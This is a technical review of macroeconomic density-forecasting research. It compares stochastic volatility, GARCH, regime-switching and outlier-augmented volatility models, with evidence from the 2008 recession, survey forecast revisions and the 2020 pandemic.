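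Clark and Ravazzolo compared the VAR's one-quarter-ahead scores with stochastic volatility (SV) and with constant variance from 2006 to 2010. Before the crisis, the SV version scored better because its forecast intervals had narrowed with the Great Moderation. When the crisis came, those narrow intervals made the outcomes look more extreme, and the constant-variance version scored better for a few quarters, until estimated volatility had risen enough for SV to regain its lead. Despite this delay, SV's average score for the whole period was good.

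The draft's average scores can be used to check whether GARCH caught up faster. They cover 1985–2007 (92 quarters) and 1985 to mid-2011 (106 quarters), so the average for the 14 quarters from 2008 onwards can be calculated from the two. The table shows the results for the American autoregressions one quarter ahead, again relative to a constant variance.

| Variable | SV, 1985–2007 | GARCH, 1985–2007 | SV, 2008–2011 | GARCH, 2008–2011 |
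|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.27 | 0.24 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| Inflation | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Unemployment | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| Bill rate | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

For growth, SV and GARCH lost almost exactly the same amount in the crisis quarters, as the earlier calculations suggest, because with typical parameters their forecast intervals widen at nearly the same speed. SV's large lead for inflation also disappeared, which supports the view that the lead came from the long calm before 2008.

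GARCH clearly handled the crisis better than SV only for unemployment, where its lead grew from 0.08 to 0.30 log points a quarter. Over 14 quarters, the larger lead adds up to about four log points, which one or two outcomes could have produced. That is too little evidence to conclude that GARCH generally reacts faster, but the record doesn't show that SV does either.

The way Clark and Ravazzolo computed the log score may also have put SV at a disadvantage. They took the mean and variance of each simulated forecast and scored a normal distribution with those values, which removes the fat tails. In the earlier mixture, where volatility is equally likely to be 1 or 2, an outcome four standard deviations from the centre has a true log score of −7.3, but the normal approximation gives −9.4. SV's actual density forecasts were therefore probably better in the worst quarters than the reported scores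 suggest.

The same approximation makes it hard to judge the VARs that combine SV with Student-t errors. The Student-t errors brought no consistent gain, but this log score cannot measure the benefit of fat tails, and CRPS gives them little weight. The CRPS ratio for growth one quarter ahead was 0.862 for SV with Student-t errors (ten degrees of freedom) and 0.864 for SV with normal errors. Clark and Ravazzolo also tried GARCH with Student-t errors, which did worse than GARCH with normal errors.

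The most serious limitation is that the sample contains only one deep recession. The data are also quarterly, so they cannot show how the models would compare if errors were observed more often. The results are good evidence that a forecaster should let the variance change, but weaker evidence about which model handles a sudden shock best.

### GARCH in a structural model

GARCH has done better in a structural model, but the comparison with SV is unreliable. *Real-Time Forecast of DSGE Models with Time-Varying Volatility in GARCH Form* takes the small DSGE model that Diebold and colleagues used and lets three of its four shocks follow GARCH processes. It uses 67 successive real-time versions of euro area data from 1995 to 2017, the shortest of which has only 23 quarters.

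The comparison between GARCH and a constant-variance model used properly out-of-sample forecasts and gave mixed results. One quarter ahead, GARCH raised the average log score for inflation from −0.85 to −0.69 but lowered the score for growth from −1.34 to −1.51. For forecasts from 2009 onwards, when the samples were longer, GARCH was better for both. The constant-variance model was better throughout for long-term inflation expectations, which are much less volatile than the other series.

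The test against SV was in-sample, so the models had already used the outcomes they were forecasting. For growth one quarter ahead, GARCH scored −1.07 and SV scored −4.72. The SV score depends heavily on the minimum value that replaces very small squared shocks before estimation takes their logs. The −4.72 came from a minimum of 10⁻⁴. Lowering the minimum to 10⁻⁸ raised the growth score to −3.05 but reduced the joint score for all four variables from −11 to −883.

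The variances of the model's shocks are between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. A minimum of 10⁻⁴ is as large as the largest variance and up to 100 times the smallest, so it can overwhelm the information in the data. SV's central forecasts were much closer to GARCH's in accuracy, with a root mean squared error for growth of 0.83 compared with 0.79. The very low density scores probably reflect a failure of this particular estimation and are weak evidence about SV in general.

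The computational argument for GARCH is stronger. Its MCMC draws were less correlated with one another than those of the SV version, so fewer draws give the same precision. This matters for a central bank that re-estimates a large structural model every quarter.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent work extends the record beyond the financial crisis but still does not cleanly compare SV with GARCH. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) evaluates forecasts of US growth, unemployment, inflation, housing starts and share returns, one and four quarters ahead. It includes autoregressions with GARCH and with SV, but its detailed results show only the better of the two in each case, so readers cannot tell which model forecast better.

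In one test, a neural network produces a central forecast, and either GARCH or SV then models the size of its errors. Because the central forecasts are identical, this comparison isolates the effect of the variance model better than most do. On average across variables, horizons and periods, the network with GARCH improved the log score by 5.9 percent relative to an autoregression with SV, and the network with SV improved it by 1.9 percent.

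These percentages are difficult to interpret because a log score changes with the units of the variable and can be close to zero, which turns a tiny difference into a large percentage. The scores themselves are more informative. For inflation one quarter ahead, GARCH scored 3.82 and SV 3.74 over 2007–2019. Over 2007–2022 they scored 3.47 and 2.72, so most of GARCH's lead came from the last three years. For growth, however, SV was slightly ahead in both periods, scoring 3.70 to GARCH's 3.63 in the longer one, which leaves out 2020.

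The strongest recent challenge to SV comes from regime-switching models. Their variance takes one of a limited number of values and can switch between them within a single period, so it does not have to climb gradually. In *Identification Verification for Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sparse Heterogeneous Markov Switching Heteroskedasticity*, Shang and Woźniak (2026) fitted such models to ten monthly US series, including industrial production, prices, credit and interest rates. Their one-month-ahead forecasts start in January 2016, and the sample ends in September 2025.

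Some of the models have two regimes. Others allow 20, more than the data are likely to need, and leave the unnecessary ones empty. The regime can be common to all ten shocks, or each shock can have its own. The benchmark has the benefit of hindsight because the researcher fixes the dates of its variance changes in advance and includes a special regime for six months from March 2020. The table shows each model's average log score for all ten variables together minus the benchmark's.

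| Volatility model | Log score relative to benchmark |
|---|---|
| 20 regimes, common to all shocks | 1.595 |
| SV | 0.761 |
| 2 regimes, common to all shocks | 0.566 |
| 20 regimes, separate for each shock | 0.179 |
| 2 regimes, separate for each shock | −4.775 |

Shang and Woźniak conclude that models with many regimes outperform stochastic volatility (SV), but only the version with common regimes produced better density forecasts. All four regime-switching models produced slightly better central forecasts, with root mean squared errors 1 to 2 percent below SV's.

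A common regime helps in a crisis because all the variables provide evidence about the same change. Suppose again that volatility is 1 in calm periods and 3 in turbulent ones, with a 10 percent prior probability of turbulence. A single error of 2 raises that probability to only 18 percent, but ten independent errors of 2 in the same month raise it to 99 percent. The same is true of SV with one common volatility, so the result may be evidence for pooling information across variables as much as for regimes.

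This ranking could also depend on a few months. The model with two separate regimes scores very low because of March 2020, April 2020 and March 2021. Without those months, it does about as well as the other regime-switching models. The best model leads SV by roughly 100 log points over the whole evaluation, and a model could lose that much by forecasting badly in one or two pandemic months.

Simulations by Shang and Woźniak suggest when regimes are worth using. They generated data with known volatility and compared each model's estimates with the true values. When volatility switched abruptly between two levels and the sample had 260 observations, SV's error was 28 percent larger than that of the model with 20 separate regimes. With 780 observations, SV was more accurate than that model under every process they tried, including the abrupt switches. Because 260 observations is 65 years of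 quarterly data, most macroeconomic forecasters have samples closer to the smaller size, at which SV does badly with sudden changes.

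## Survey forecast errors and the 2008 recession

Most comparisons of variance models don't isolate the effect of the variance model, because changing it also changes the estimated coefficients and therefore the central forecast. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their central forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and modelling only the size of the errors, so any difference in accuracy comes from the intervals. The study appeared in a journal in 2020, but the results below come from the 2018 draft.

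In the middle of each quarter, the survey's panelists forecast that quarter and the next four. The latest published GDP figure at that point covers the previous quarter, so even the forecast for the current quarter has an error. Clark and colleagues used the panel's average forecasts of growth, unemployment and the GDP price index from 1969 to early 2018, and of consumer prices and the three-month Treasury bill rate from 1981.

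### Splitting an error into revisions

Survey forecast errors do not fit the usual stochastic volatility model because the periods they cover overlap. For example, bad news in the fourth quarter affects the errors of two forecasts, the one made in the second quarter for the fourth quarter and the one made in the third quarter for the first quarter of the next year. These errors are therefore correlated, whereas the usual model assumes that successive errors are uncorrelated and have a changing variance.

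The solution starts from an identity. Let f(s, t+2) be the forecast made in quarter s for growth in quarter t+2, and y(t+2) the outcome. The error of the forecast made in quarter t is

y(t+2) − f(t, t+2) = [y(t+2) − f(t+2, t+2)] + [f(t+2, t+2) − f(t+1, t+2)] + [f(t+1, t+2) − f(t, t+2)]

The right-hand side only adds and subtracts the two later forecasts, so the equation holds however the panel makes its forecasts. The first bracket is the error of the last forecast, made during quarter t+2. The other two brackets are revisions from one survey to the next.

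Suppose a survey forecasts growth of 2.5 percent for two quarters ahead. The next survey lowers the forecast to 1.5 percent, the one after that lowers it to −1.0 percent, and the first published figure is −2.0 percent. The two-quarter-ahead error of −4.5 points is the sum of the two revisions, −1.0 and −2.5, and the current-quarter error of −1.0.

If forecasters use all the information they have, their next revision can't be predicted from earlier ones. The current-quarter error and the two revisions are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the two-quarter error. With standard deviations of 1.4 for the current-quarter error, 1.0 for the later revision and 0.6 for the earlier one, the two-quarter error has a standard deviation of √(1.96 + 1.00 + 0.36), or 1.82. If the standard deviations of both revisions double and that of the current-quarter error stays the same,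 it rises to 2.72.

Each survey supplies five observations per variable: the error in the previous survey's forecast for its own quarter, and the revisions to the forecasts for the current quarter and the next three. The forecast four quarters ahead has no revision because the previous survey did not reach that far. Each of the five series has its own log variance, which follows a random walk, and a triangular matrix links the series as in the VARs described earlier. Changes in the five log variances can also be correlated. To produce an interval, Clark and colleagues simulated the series forward and added up the components of each forecast error.

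Clark and colleagues explained in a 2017 draft that an autoregression with SV has one volatility behind the forecast errors at every horizon, so the errors' volatilities move exactly together. In the survey data they moved together strongly but not perfectly, so this simpler model would have missed part of the pattern.

### Why revisions shorten the delay

Forecast revisions can reflect a shock before statisticians publish the outcome. When forecasters cut their projections for the coming year, the model uses those cuts as soon as the survey is added. A method based on completed forecast errors also requires the GDP figures, which for a forecast four quarters ahead are published more than a year after the forecast.

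Five observations a quarter also provide more information about volatility than one. With a volatility innovation variance of 0.04 and one error a quarter, the estimate takes 4.9 quarters to close half the gap after a small, lasting change in volatility. If all five series shared exactly the same volatility, the noise variance would fall from 2 to 0.4, the gain would rise from 0.132 to 0.270, and the half-life would fall to 2.2 quarters.

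The same assumption speeds up the response to a large change. Suppose volatility rises from 1 to 4 and every observation is as large as the new volatility. The estimate reaches 1.9 after one survey and 3.0 after four, compared with 1.5 and 2.3 when there is only one error a quarter. This is the best case, because the actual volatilities only partly move together. Even in this case, a nominal 68 percent interval would cover only 55 percent of outcomes a year after the change.

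The method depends on revisions being hard to predict, but survey forecasters sometimes revise in the same direction several surveys in a row. Adding up the variances of the revisions then understates the uncertainty. If three revisions each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.73 when they are uncorrelated, but 2.19 when each pair has a correlation of 0.3.

### Accuracy from 1984 to 2017

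Clark and colleagues compared their model with a rolling window of the last 60 quarterly errors at each horizon, a simplified version of what central banks do. They re-estimated both at every survey date. The evaluation starts around 1984 for the first three variables in the table and in 1996 for the other two. Each range covers forecasts for the current quarter and each of the next four.

| Variable | Coverage of 68% intervals, SV | Coverage of 68% intervals, window | Reduction in CRPS with SV |
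|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 68.4–75.8% | 77.6–79.6% | 3.0–9.3% |
| Unemployment | 61.2–70.8% | 73.0–87.3% | 1.8–3.6% |
| GDP price inflation | 70.7–73.5% | 75.0–79.6% | 1.0–3.0% |
| Consumer price inflation | 65.5–72.1% | 64.7–72.1% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Treasury bill rate | 50.0–77.7% | 79.1–88.2% | 6.9–14.0% |

SV had the lower CRPS for every variable at every horizon. All the improvements for growth and most of those for unemployment and the bill rate were statistically significant, but none for inflation were. The gains are smaller than in some VAR studies, probably because those studies also count improvements in the central forecast.

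The main problem with the window's intervals was that they were too wide, probably largely because of the Great Moderation. In early 1984, all 60 errors in the window came from the volatile years before the Great Moderation, and the last of them did not drop out until about 1999. The SV intervals narrowed much sooner. SV's better coverage for growth is therefore weak evidence of how well it works when volatility rises suddenly.

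SV's advantage depends only partly on the window's length. In the 2017 draft, a 40-quarter window instead of a 60-quarter one came close to SV's coverage for growth and GDP price inflation, but SV kept its advantage in CRPS. SV also stayed ahead of an 80-quarter window.

The stochastic volatility model's coverage was worst for the bill rate four quarters ahead, where a nominal 68 percent interval contained only half the outcomes. For unemployment, coverage fell from about 71 percent in the current quarter to 62 percent four quarters ahead. Successive forecast revisions that tend to go in the same direction would produce this pattern, because their effect accumulates with the horizon.

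Clark and colleagues therefore tried a version of the model in which past revisions help to predict later ones. It cut CRPS relative to the window by 6 to 12 percent for unemployment and 21 to 30 percent for the bill rate, far more than the basic model did, but made forecasts of GDP price inflation 2 to 6 percent worse than the window's. Part of the larger gains came from correcting the survey's central forecasts, so they do not measure the benefit of SV alone.

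A constant-variance model of the revisions produced slightly better forecasts than the window of completed errors, and SV improved on both. Applying SV to the overlapping errors generally worked less well than applying it to the revisions. Forcing the volatilities at all five horizons to move together made no consistent difference, and neither did modelling growth, unemployment and inflation jointly.

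The case for SV is weaker with the Greenbook, the forecasts that the Federal Reserve Board's staff prepare before policy meetings. The *Supplemental Appendix* by Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2018) applies the method to these forecasts and evaluates the results over 1980 to 2011. SV reduced CRPS for growth by 2.6 to 6.5 percent, but its intervals covered 75 to 84 percent of outcomes, compared with 75 to 80 percent for the window. At most horizons, SV's intervals for growth covered too many outcomes by at least as much as the window's did.

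### The crisis, survey by survey

Before the recession, SV intervals were narrow. Clark, Ganics and Mertens (2022), in *What Is the Predictive Value of SPF Point and Density Forecasts?*, looked back at forecasts of 2008 growth made in the third quarter of 2007. They used a related SV model and a constant-variance model, both centred on the survey's forecasts. The SV model gave very weak growth a lower probability than the constant-variance model did, and a lower one than the forecasters themselves reported in the survey.

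The recession lasted from December 2007 to June 2009. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, between the third-quarter and fourth-quarter surveys. The table shows the new information the model received from each survey around that date.

| Survey | Latest current-quarter error | Quarters covered by the new revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, third quarter | 2008 Q2 | 2008 Q3 to 2009 Q2 |
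| 2008, fourth quarter | 2008 Q3 | 2008 Q4 to 2009 Q3 |
| 2009, first quarter | 2008 Q4 | 2009 Q1 to 2009 Q4 |
| 2009, second quarter | 2009 Q1 | 2009 Q2 to 2010 Q1 |
| 2009, third quarter | 2009 Q2 | 2009 Q3 to 2010 Q2 |

The third-quarter survey came too early to reflect Lehman's failure, so its intervals could not widen in response. In the fourth-quarter survey, the model had no GDP figure for the quarter in progress, but it had the panel's revisions to its growth forecasts for that quarter and the next three. The first estimate of fourth-quarter GDP came at the end of January 2009, in time for the next survey. The revisions therefore allowed the model to respond one quarter earlier than any method that needed the GDP outcome.

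The head start was greater for longer horizons. If the panel cut its forecast for the third quarter of 2009 in the late 2008 survey, the cut affected the model's volatility estimate immediately, but it became part of a completed forecast error only about a year later, when the GDP figure for that quarter appeared.

The chart scales in the 2018 draft suggest that most of the news appeared in forecast revisions. Between 1984 and 2017, no forecast for growth in the current quarter was more than 3 percentage points too high, even during the crisis. The chart of errors four quarters ahead needs a scale that runs down to −10. By the identity, revisions must account for any part of a long-horizon error that is not in the current-quarter error. A model that used only current-quarter errors would have had much weaker evidence that volatility had risen.

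Clark and colleagues compared real-time volatility estimates with full-sample ones and found that the real-time estimates rose with "a little delay" around recessions. They did not measure the delay in quarters. The gap between the two estimates would overstate how late the model was, because full-sample estimates use later data and start to rise before a shock.

The intervals most likely began to widen within one survey of Lehman's failure but took several more to widen fully. The survey dates support the first part. The second follows from the earlier calculation, in which the volatility estimate had moved less than a third of the way to its new level after one survey and two-thirds of the way after four. That calculation assumes a volatility innovation variance of 0.04 and a single jump in volatility, so the actual adjustment may have been faster or slower. The delay was certainly longer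 if measured from the start of the recession in December 2007.

Estimated volatility did eventually change a great deal. Its peaks over the whole sample were typically three to four times its lows.

For consumer price inflation, by contrast, the real-time intervals probably widened too much, as an SV model's intervals do after an isolated large error. Inflation fell unexpectedly when commodity prices collapsed, and the real-time estimate of its volatility rose more than the full-sample estimate. With later errors included, the model attributed less of the surprise to a lasting change in volatility.

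### What a long-sample coverage rate leaves out

The coverage rates for 1984–2017 can't show how well SV performed in the crisis, because the six quarters from the start of 2008 to the middle of 2009 make up only 4 percent of the sample. For current-quarter growth, 98 of about 136 outcomes (72 percent) fell inside the SV interval.

The published average is compatible with 75 percent coverage in the other 130 quarters if all six outcomes fell outside the interval, and with 71 percent if all six fell inside. The difference is about the same as the standard error of the coverage rate, 4 percentage points, so even complete failure in the crisis would barely have been noticeable in the average.

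Intervals that are too narrow early in a crisis and too wide later can have the right coverage on average. A better test would compare the interval with the outcome in each quarter, although a single deep recession would provide only a handful of observations.

### Fan charts through the pandemic

Later versions of the method extend the intervals to several years ahead. In *Constructing Fan Charts from the Ragged Edge of SPF Forecasts*, Clark, Ganics and Mertens (2024) used the survey's forecasts for whole calendar years as well as single quarters to produce fan charts, in which bands around a central forecast usually widen with the horizon.

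Calendar-year forecasts are awkward to use because their horizon shrinks as the year goes on. A forecast for 2025 extends 15 quarters ahead in the first quarter of 2022 but only 12 in the fourth. The model fills in the missing quarterly forecasts to match the annual ones, but it has to allow for small inconsistencies because the last quarter of a year has a weight of only 1/16 in the formula for annual-average GDP growth. If only that quarter were left to adjust, a 0.1-point discrepancy in the annual figure would change the quarter's forecast by 1.6 points.

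The volatility model also changed. One volatility now drives the revisions for horizons up to three quarters, and a second drives those for longer horizons and also affects the shorter ones. Each returns to a normal level. A random factor can also raise the variance for a single quarter, so the errors have fat tails and an extreme quarter need not imply a lasting rise in volatility.

These intervals widened notably after the 2007–2009 recession, narrowed quickly in the recovery, and widened again for a time a few years into it. In 2020 they temporarily widened far more than ever before. At the end of 2023, uncertainty about growth and unemployment was still above its pre-pandemic level.

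In the fan-chart paper, Clark and colleagues also compared their model's intervals with the Federal Reserve's 20-year error ranges. After the 2007–2009 recession, the official ranges widened "too late and too little" relative to the model's intervals, rather than relative to actual outcomes. Forecast errors rarely fell outside the official ranges because those were already so wide, but they fell outside the model's narrower intervals fairly regularly.

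The narrower bands do not always contain the intended share of outcomes. The table shows the share that fell inside nominal 68 percent intervals for forecasts made from 1990 to 2023, using the version of the model that allows revisions to be predictable. Clark and colleagues found similar shares with the version that assumes revisions are unpredictable.

| Quarters ahead | GDP growth | GDP price inflation | Consumer price inflation | Unemployment |
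|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 55.9% | 66.2% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 62.2% | 60.7% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 56.1% | 62.9% | 64.4% | 68.9% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 65.6% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| 16 | 66.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 48.3% |

For growth forecasts from the current quarter to four quarters ahead, coverage was 50 to 58 percent, compared with 68 to 76 percent in the 2018 draft. Results were similar in a sample that ended before the pandemic, so the pandemic does not explain the lower coverage.

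Data revisions probably explain part of the low coverage. The 2024 paper fits its model to the gap between the forecast and the first published figure, but scores growth and GDP price inflation against an estimate published a quarter later. The 2018 draft used the first figure for both purposes. Consistent with this, current-quarter coverage was far too low only for the two variables that statisticians revise substantially. But revisions would have to be slightly larger than the original forecast errors to explain the whole drop from 68 to 50 percent, so there are probably other causes.

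Unemployment forecasts had the reverse pattern, with intervals that were too wide at short horizons and much too narrow four years ahead. After 2009, unemployment repeatedly fell faster than the panel expected. Several years of errors in the same direction are a problem with the central forecast, and a volatility estimate that adjusted faster would not remove them.

Another way to adjust the intervals is to use the probabilities that survey forecasters assign to several ranges of annual growth. In the 2022 paper, Clark and colleagues reweighted the model's simulated paths to match these probabilities while changing the distribution as little as possible. For example, if the model's probability of negative growth were 10 percent and the survey's were 20 percent, every path with negative growth would count twice as much, and every other path would count one-ninth less.

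This adjustment reduced the surge in uncertainty early in the pandemic, when forecasters could apply judgement that past errors did not reflect. But it did not consistently improve accuracy over the whole period from 1992. It helped most with growth forecasts from 2009 to 2016, mainly because the stated probabilities implied lower average growth than the panel's central forecasts, which were too optimistic about the recovery.

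## The 2020 pandemic and models that let volatility spike and fall back

In April 2020, US payroll employment fell by about 15 percent, nearly 16 times the previous record monthly fall. Because of emergency government payments, real personal income rose by about 12 percent that month, three times the previous record rise. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) tests how VARs perform with such data. Its VARs use the past 12 months of 16 monthly US series, including income, consumption, employment, prices, share prices and long-term interest rates. The data run from March 1959 to March 2021. The study appeared in a journal in 2024, but the numbers below come from the 2022 manuscript.

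Payroll growth in the study is 1,200 times the monthly change in log employment. This is roughly an annual percentage rate, but it can fall below −100, and it was about −180 in April 2020.

### Standard SV in the spring of 2020

The study's standard SV model is the triangular VAR with random-walk log variances. In early 2020, its estimated volatility for payroll growth was below 10, so the April error was about 18 standard deviations or more. The other models had similar volatility estimates before the pandemic, and they did not predict the first large error either.

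After that, standard SV widened its intervals quickly. Estimated volatility for payroll growth peaked near 60 in April. The model allows changes in the 16 log variances to be correlated, so large errors in many series at once probably reinforced one another.

The intervals then stayed wide. With data through September, estimated volatility was still near 20, at least twice its level before the pandemic. For the next month's change in employment, a volatility of 60 gives a 68 percent interval of plus or minus 5 percent of all jobs, and a volatility of 20 gives plus or minus 1.7 percent. Because log variance follows a random walk in the model, the forecasts carried each of these levels forward.

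The SV model's central forecasts were much better than the constant-variance VAR's. Employment rose in May, but with data through April, the constant-variance model's median forecast of payroll growth for that month was about −136 percent, compared with −17.8 percent for the SV model.

An earlier draft by Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2021) explains the difference with a one-variable autoregression, y(t) = b·y(t−1) + e(t). If the forecaster's prior for b has mean b₀ and variance ω², and the error variance in month t is σ²(t), the estimate after one more observation is

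(1 − κ)·b₀ + κ·y(t)/y(t−1), where κ = ω²/[ω² + σ²(t)/y(t−1)²]

The larger the error variance, the smaller the weight κ on the new observation. Suppose b₀ is 0.5, ω is 0.1, and growth is −10 in March and −180 in April. A constant-variance model spreads April's squared error over 60 years of data, which gives a volatility of about 7, so κ is 2 percent and the estimate of b jumps to 0.85. If the model instead lets volatility rise to 60 in April, κ is only 0.03 percent and b stays at about 0.5.

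Down-weighting an extreme observation limits its effect on the estimated coefficient, but the forecast still starts from that observation. Even with b at 0.5, the forecast for the following month is 0.5 × (−180), or −90 percent.

The SV model's forecast intervals in March, April and June 2020 were typically even wider than the constant-variance model's, which were already enormous. With data through April, the 68 percent interval for payroll growth a year ahead was 100 points wide or more.

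### Adding a one-month scale factor

Carriero and colleagues' remedy is to let volatility jump for one month without changing the lasting level. Their first version, outlier-augmented SV (SVO), multiplies each volatility by a scale factor, o(t):

e(t) = √λ(t) · o(t) · z(t)

o(t) = 1 with probability 1 − p

o(t) is uniform between 2 and 20 with probability p

The log of the persistent variance λ still follows a random walk, while a scale factor o temporarily multiplies volatility. If √λ is 2 and o is 10, volatility is 20 in that month and returns to about 2 in the next, when o is back to 1. Stock and Watson used this kind of scale factor in a 2016 model of inflation. In the VAR, each variable has its own outlier probability p, and the scale factors are independent across variables and months.

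The second version, SVO-t, adds a factor for smaller and more frequent surprises:

e(t) = √λ(t) · o(t) · q(t) · z(t)

where q² has an inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters equal to d/2. This gives q·z a Student-t distribution with d degrees of freedom, an approach that Jacquier, Polson and Rossi introduced to SV models in 2004.

Student-t errors produce moderate surprises more often than the scale factor o does, but extreme ones less often. With d = 3 and no scale factor, errors exceed three times √λ in 5.8 percent of months and ten times √λ in 0.2 percent. With o alone and p = 1/48, they do so in 1.8 and 0.7 percent of months.

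Estimation takes little extra computing time. In each MCMC iteration, the forecaster also draws the outlier factors and the outlier probabilities. The prior for the outlier probability p implies one outlier every four years in SVO and every ten years in SVO-t, and it carries as much weight as ten years of data.

The estimates of p differ greatly between series. In SVO, p is 3.19 percent a month for real income, about 1.1 percent for payrolls and 0.3 percent for housing starts. If the prior counts as 2.5 outliers in 120 months, these estimates imply about 25 outliers in the data for income, seven for payrolls and none for housing starts. In SVO-t, the best estimate of d is 3 for about half the series. For six others it is above 20, which makes the t distribution almost normal.

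The SVO-t estimate of payroll volatility for April 2020 was near 90, compared with 60 for SV. But the lasting part, √λ, rose no more than eightfold during the year and peaked at about 12. Barring another outlier, the SVO-t forecast of the next month's volatility was therefore about a fifth of the SV figure. Data from later in the year did not change this result.

### A spike and a lasting rise look the same at first

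Suppose normal volatility is 1 and a large error arrives. Volatility may have been 10 for that month only, or it may have risen to 10 permanently. The first error is equally likely under both explanations, so it provides no evidence about which is right.

The next interval therefore depends on the forecaster's prior odds that the rise in volatility is temporary. If those odds are nine to one, the 68 percent interval for the following month is plus or minus 1.15, and the 95 percent interval is plus or minus 6.7. With even odds, the 68 percent interval is plus or minus 4.75. If the rise is certain to last, the 68 percent interval is plus or minus 10.

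A second observation is much more informative. If the odds of a spike start at nine to one, an error of 1 in the next month raises them to about 55 to one. An error of 3 reduces them to roughly even, and an error of 5 makes a lasting rise almost certain.

The larger the error, the more SVO's prior favours a spike. The table shows the probability that a single error is an outlier when p is 1/48 and the forecaster's uncertainty about log variance has a variance of 0.30, as in the earlier calculations.

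| Size of the error, in predicted standard deviations | Probability of an outlier |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% |

An error of ten standard deviations would require either an outlier, which happens every few years, or a jump in log variance that is almost impossible with φ = 0.04. Because of these assumptions, the error is classified as an outlier before any data show whether volatility will fall back.

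This choice can leave forecast intervals too narrow if volatility has risen permanently. Suppose every error from now on is ten times the old volatility. Under the same assumptions, it takes about five such errors before an explanation with no outliers becomes as probable as one that treats each error as a separate outlier. Until then, SVO intervals widen little, whereas standard SV intervals would have widened after the first month. An outlier component shortens the time that intervals stay too wide after a spike, but it can delay their widening at the start of a long crisis.

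Carriero and colleagues decided against letting outliers last for several months because macroeconomic samples are so short that a forecaster could hardly distinguish persistent outliers from changes in λ.

They also tried a single scale factor common to all 16 series, since a crisis usually affects many at once. With this version, they found virtually no outliers before the pandemic, and during it only from March to June 2020. The common factor had no advantage over separate ones, probably because most earlier outliers affected one series at a time. For example, industrial production rebounded sharply in December 1959 after a steel strike.

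### Which model fitted best

Carriero and colleagues compared the models by their total log predictive scores for all 16 series one month ahead. The table shows each model's total minus that of standard SV. "Outliers missing" is a standard SV model that ignores observations flagged as extreme.

| Forecasts made in | SVO | SVO-t | Outliers missing | Constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1984 | 33 | 8 | 17 | −250 |
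| 1985–2007 | −10 | −42 | −7 | −385 |
| 2008–2014 | 30 | 22 | −56 | −236 |
| March 2020 to February 2021 | 233 | 225 | −740 | −8,167 |
| July 2020 to February 2021 | −1 | 3 | −66 | −618 |

SVO fitted the pandemic best. Standard SV fitted the calm years from 1985 to 2007 best, but it beat SVO by only about 0.04 log points a month for all 16 series together. With the same λ, the density of any outcome under SVO is at least 1 − p times its density under standard SV, so SVO can't trail by more than about 0.02 log points a month on one series when p is 1/48.

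Nearly all of SVO's gain in the pandemic came from forecasts made between March and June 2020. The most likely reason is that SVO has fatter tails. If an error is 20 times the predicted volatility, and the variance for the uncertainty about log variance is again 0.30, the log score is about −28 for standard SV and about −9 for SVO. Twelve errors of that size among the 64 outcomes from those four months would account for the whole gain of 234 log points.

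These tails hardly affect the usual intervals. With p at 1/48, the outlier component widens a 68 percent interval by about 3 percent, so SVO's interval missed the collapse in employment as badly as standard SV's did. SVO had a much better log score because it assigned the collapse a small probability, whereas standard SV assigned it a probability of practically zero.

From July onwards, SVO and SVO-t fitted no better than standard SV. SVO-t's lead of 3 log points averages 0.025 over 128 outcomes. If SV's intervals had been far too wide after the spring, SV should have trailed by more. Carriero and colleagues call the narrower SVO-t intervals more reasonable, but describe this as their subjective assessment. The excess width may have mattered more at longer horizons, but the pandemic sample is too short to test this.

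### Treating outliers as missing

The missing-data version flags an observation if its distance from the series median is more than five times the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. It excludes flagged values when estimating the coefficients and volatilities. When forecasting, it replaces them with estimates, which solves the starting-point problem in the autoregression above.

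In this version, payroll volatility peaked at only about 8 in April 2020, and the intervals were mostly very narrow. The unemployment rate was an exception because it never crossed the threshold. The model therefore kept all the unemployment data from the pandemic, and its unemployment intervals in September and December were wider than SVO-t's.

Treating outliers as missing data made forecasts much worse during the pandemic. The missing-data version scored 740 log points below standard SV and 972 below SVO (the paper's text gives about 950). The model discards each extreme observation after the fact but doesn't allow for future ones, so it assigns each new one a very low probability. This made little difference before the pandemic, since in the 2021 draft the missing-data version forecast about as well as SVO-t from 1975 to 2017.

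### Accuracy before the pandemic

Carriero and colleagues also compared SVO-t with standard SV over 1975–2017, re-estimating both every month. They used the April 2021 version of the data throughout, so the test does not account for later revisions. The table shows SVO-t's CRPS divided by that of standard SV for eight of the 16 series.

| Series | 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
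| Real income | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Industrial production | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Payrolls | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Share prices | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Consumer prices | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Housing starts | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

At 12 months, SVO-t reduced CRPS by 2 to 6 percent for nine series and made little or no difference for the other seven. At 24 months, the largest reduction was 15 percent, for real income, which has the most outliers. The central forecasts were almost equally accurate in most cases, so the gains came mainly from better intervals.

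The gains grow with the horizon, probably because of φ. Standard SV can explain an outlier only through a large step in log variance, which raises the estimate of φ. In SVO-t, o or q accounts for much of the surprise, so φ can be smaller. The effect of this difference accumulates over the horizon when log variance follows a random walk. With a monthly φ of 0.05, the forecast standard deviation is 33 percent larger for 24 months ahead than for next month, compared with 12 percent larger with a φ of 0.02.

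Carriero and colleagues recommend SVO-t because it forecast slightly better than SVO at long horizons, even though SVO had the better log scores. CRPS gives extreme outcomes much less weight than the log score does, so the two measures can rank the models in opposite order.

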